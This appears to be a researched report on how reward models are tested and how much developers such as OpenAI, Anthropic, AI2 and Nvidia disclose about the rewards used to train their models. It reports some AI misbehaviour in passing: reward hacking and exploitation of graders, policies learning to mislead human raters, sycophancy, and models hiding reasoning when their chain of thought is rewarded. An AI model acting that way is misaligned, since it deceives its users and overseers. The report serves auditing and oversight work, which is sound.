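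Developers can test a reward model with **best-of-N sampling**, raising N and independently checking the quality of the answers the reward model chooses. Frick and colleagues did this with up to 32 answers whose correctness a program could verify. On a coding benchmark, many reward models chose worse answers as N grew. Wen and colleagues found that, as N grew, reward models with similar accuracy differed in how much gold reward declined, from almost not at all to clearly. But choosing the best of 32 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, and reinforcement learning often goes further. Best-of-N also ignores the gaps between scores, so it cannot reveal whether a model will learn slowly from the reward.

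Developers can test a reward model with a short training run. The run should use the same policy, algorithm and kind of prompts as the full run, because Razin's and Malik's results show that a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Developers should grade several checkpoints, not just the last. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the gold judge's rating of a policy trained with a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A test run that stopped at the peak would not have shown the decline. If the reward is based on a rubric, developers can also track the exploitation rate, which is the share of newly earned credit that stronger judges reject.

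**People or an independent judge model should make fresh comparisons** of answers from the trained policy and the original, with the source of each answer hidden. Small improvements take many votes to detect. The best policy in Frick's experiment gained 38 rating points, which means it would win only about 55% of comparisons with the original. Even with about 2,000 votes per policy, the margin of error was roughly 10 points either way. A judge model is cheaper than people, but it may share the reward model's errors, as happened with the refusing policy in the Meta experiments. People should therefore read at least a sample of the answers, with more time to check them than the readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had.

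## What do developers disclose about their rewards?

The tests in the last section all require access to the reward. For the most widely used chatbots, only the developer has that access, so even a reward that its builders can read may be closed to everyone else. Outsiders depend on what developers publish, which ranges from complete training recipes to a description of how the finished model should behave.

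### What an outsider would need

In February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a new kind of document, the Reward Report, for systems trained by reinforcement learning. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) set out its six sections. Developers would state which measures are in the reward, which ones they only monitor, how they scaled several terms into one, and what reward hacking they know about. They would also name the events that should trigger a revision and keep a changelog. OpenAI disclosed the thumbs-up signal used in a GPT-4o update only after withdrawing that update. An up-to-date changelog would have listed the signal from the start.

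*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) proposes a list of disclosures specifically for RLHF. Developers would describe how they chose and trained their labellers, how they picked the examples, what kind of feedback they collected and how they checked its consistency. For the reward model, they would give the loss function, explain how it treats disagreement between labellers, and report test results, including those from deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

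Under both proposals, developers would mainly provide descriptions, which are not enough for others to rerun an analysis. Movva's study of what people reward needed the preference data itself, and Christian's one-word tests needed the reward models. A fuller disclosure list would therefore cover who gave the labels and under what instructions, the preference data, the reward model (or the criteria and prompts, if a judge does the grading), the weights between objectives, and the results of tests for exploitation.

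These items are harder to interpret separately. Someone with the data can see that labellers chose long answers, but can't tell whether the developer asked them to without also seeing the instructions. Similarly, access to a reward model isn't enough to tell how much its score counted relative to a safety reward unless the developer also discloses the weight given to each.

### Open releases

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published nearly all of this for Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1 and released in November 2024. It released the training data, the code and the model weights from each training stage. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels by rating answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the researchers averaged the four ratings with equal weight. Anyone can read the prompt that instructed GPT-4o how to rate the answers.

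Tülu 3 learned from these labels through DPO, which uses no separate reward model. The policies before and after this stage are both public, so anyone can compute the implied reward and see how strongly training came to favour one answer over another. The institute also published a reward model, which it used to initialise the critic in a later reinforcement learning stage. GPT-4o remains closed, so outsiders can see its preferences but can't examine the network that produced them.

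Nvidia's HelpSteer2, also from 2024, contains human ratings of two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. At least three people rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia published the ratings along with reward models trained on them, including one with 340 billion parameters. Because that model was public, Frick and colleagues could train a policy on its choices and find that voters rated the resulting policy poorly.

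Most known faults in particular reward models were found in open models like these. Lambert's 2024 Interconnects article *Why reward models are key for alignment* describes a simple test that involved feeding an open reward model the sentence "I love to walk the dog, what do you like?" one word at a time. The fragment ending at "you" scored 2.38, higher than the complete question, which scored 1.30. Reward models learn from finished answers, so the odd score may have no effect on training, but anyone with the weights can look for such cases.

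Outsiders mostly have to guess whether the rewards behind ChatGPT or Claude have similar faults. Lambert's 2023 Interconnects article *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* called for OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer to let researchers query its reward models. A year later, he noted that no top laboratory had released one. Sharma's sycophancy study is a partial exception. It reported how the reward model behind Claude 2 scored false answers, a result Anthropic could publish without releasing the model.

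### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Both companies publish long statements of how they want their models to behave, and both have given up copyright in them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls OpenAI's statement, the Model Spec, "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves out the training recipe. It is written mainly for people, not the model. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganised the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

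Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) has a more direct role in training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Such rankings are preference data, so Claude supplies some of the labels itself. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic says that crowd workers also help through "preference selection". The card doesn't describe the workers' instructions or explain how their choices are weighted against Claude's rankings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary of the November card.

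Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, scores the company's disclosures about Claude 4. The first 18 points all concern data, and Anthropic earned three of them. It earned none for its sources of human-written data, its instructions to the people who produce the data, or their pay and location. Anthropic had published labelling instructions with earlier research, but the assessors couldn't tell whether the company still used them. Some points required very little disclosure. For example, the sample answer on the purpose of synthetic data is one sentence saying which model wrote the candidate answers that people chose between.

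OpenAI used to publish more of this kind of detail. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported how many labellers worked on InstructGPT, how often they agreed and how accurately the reward model predicted their choices. The table compares the two open releases with what the companies publish about their current models.

| | Tülu 3 | HelpSteer2 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers and instructions | GPT-4o and its prompt | People and their guidelines | Outside the Spec's scope | Crowd workers and Claude, without the workers' instructions |
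| Preference data | Published | Published | Only from older research | Only from older research |
| Reward model or criteria | Published, along with the policies that give DPO's implied reward | Published | Principles in the Spec | Principles in the constitution |
| Weights between objectives | Equal | Published | Not published | Not published |
| Tests for exploitation | Anyone can run them | Anyone can run them | Tests of the finished models' behaviour | A section on reward hacking in the system card |

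### From a stated intention to a reward

Before a statement of intended behaviour can affect the model, people or other models have to interpret it when they label or rank answers, a reward has to capture those judgments, and the policy has to learn what the reward was meant to teach. Interpretation alone can change the result. In Gaebler's experiments, models given the same constitution disagreed about whether flattery should count for or against an answer.

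OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the text, training may accidentally teach something contrary to it, training can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. The lag is partly deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported OpenAI as saying that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October update (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). So when a model breaks the Spec, an outsider can't tell whether the reward is wrong, the model is out of date or its training failed to generalise.

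Some published commitments are about the reward itself. OpenAI states in the Spec that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. An outsider can't tell from the model's behaviour whether OpenAI keeps this commitment, because people may keep returning to a helpful model as well as to one trained to hold their attention. A developer could also leave engagement out of the reward but still select for it by releasing whichever candidate model people use most. An auditor would therefore need to check how the developer chooses between models as well as which terms are in the reward.

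Developers can also be mistaken about their own reward. Many try to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, out of the reward, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic took a long time to notice the error. It reported the error itself, which counts in its favour, but even an honest description of the reward written before it noticed would have been wrong.

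### What could show that the two match

Some evidence about training has come from a model's own output. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, as Willison (2026) recounts, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. A model that can recite a text has almost certainly trained on it, but this does not show whether the reward favoured answers that follow the text.

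Behavioural tests come closer. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) provides 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median grade is at least 6. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise comes from judging older models against a newer version of the Spec. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, so the results give little evidence about exploitation. The grader also comes from the same company as the models, so it may miss the same faults as the graders used in training.

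OpenAI already has most of what it would need for a more direct test. To check the grading instructions, Guo and Wolfe's team wrote hypothetical answers to each prompt, and people labelled them as compliant or not. OpenAI could run its production reward on these answers and publish how often the compliant one scores higher, without giving outsiders access to the reward model. If it tested one pair per prompt and the compliant answer scored higher 95% of the time, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points. A breakdown by clause would be more useful than the total, since a reward could do well overall and still score flattering answers higher than compliant ones.

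Agreement on fixed pairs is not enough, for the reasons in the last section. An auditor could also use the reward to pick the best of N responses, and have independent graders check whether the chosen responses comply more or less with the Spec or constitution as N grows. If compliance falls, the reward conflicts with the text on the kinds of responses that training will push the policy toward.

The auditor would also need to check that training used the reward under test. It could sample stored training episodes at random and compare the reward function's actual inputs with the intended ones. If 8% of episodes contain an error, a sample of 50 has a 98% chance of including at least one. Random sampling can miss rarer errors. Redwood Research describes another error in Opus 4.6 that affected far fewer episodes, concentrated near the end of training, so an auditor should sample each stage separately.

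### Reasons to keep a reward private

In its answers to Stanford CRFM, Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for not disclosing more. Preference data is expensive, and a rival with access to a good reward model could label as many answers as it liked. Lambert replied in 2023 that reward models seemed to carry less of this risk than the chatbots themselves, whose outputs people were already using to train other models. That reply is weaker now, because in a design like DeepSeek-V4's the policy is also the judge, so publishing the reward model would mean publishing the product. But the competition argument does not cover everything on the list, since a developer could publish the judge's rubrics, or the share of labels that came from people, without releasing any weights.

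Privacy matters most for the preference data. Conversations contain personal details, and Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that training data may include users' feedback and data they have permitted it to use. Removing names may not be enough to protect a labeller whose choices on political and moral questions are still linked to one another. But cutting those links would rule out some research, since Movva and colleagues could study individual tastes only by knowing which choices came from the same person. These privacy concerns don't apply to labelling instructions, pay or agreement rates. Stanford CRFM asks developers to name only the countries where at least a quarter of the workers live.

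It is less clear that publishing a reward model makes it easier to exploit. The model being trained can already find the reward model's errors through the scores it receives. The danger is greater with the next model, whose training text may describe the reward model used to train it. Højmark and colleagues changed models' behaviour by training them on documents about what a grader preferred, and a published list of a real reward model's faults might have a similar effect. Developers could filter such lists out of the training text or publish them only after retiring the reward model, though a new reward model trained on the same preference data would probably share some of the faults.

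Casper and colleagues suggest that developers disclose privately to auditors where publication would spread dangerous capabilities, and the same arrangement could protect trade secrets and labellers. How much an audit achieves depends on the auditor's access. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, the one team that failed could only converse with the model. The public would also have to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see, so the auditor should at least publish its methods and pass rates. An audit also covers only the reward in place at the time. Gilbert's update triggers would help if they required the developer to call the auditor back before release whenever it added a reward signal or changed a weight.
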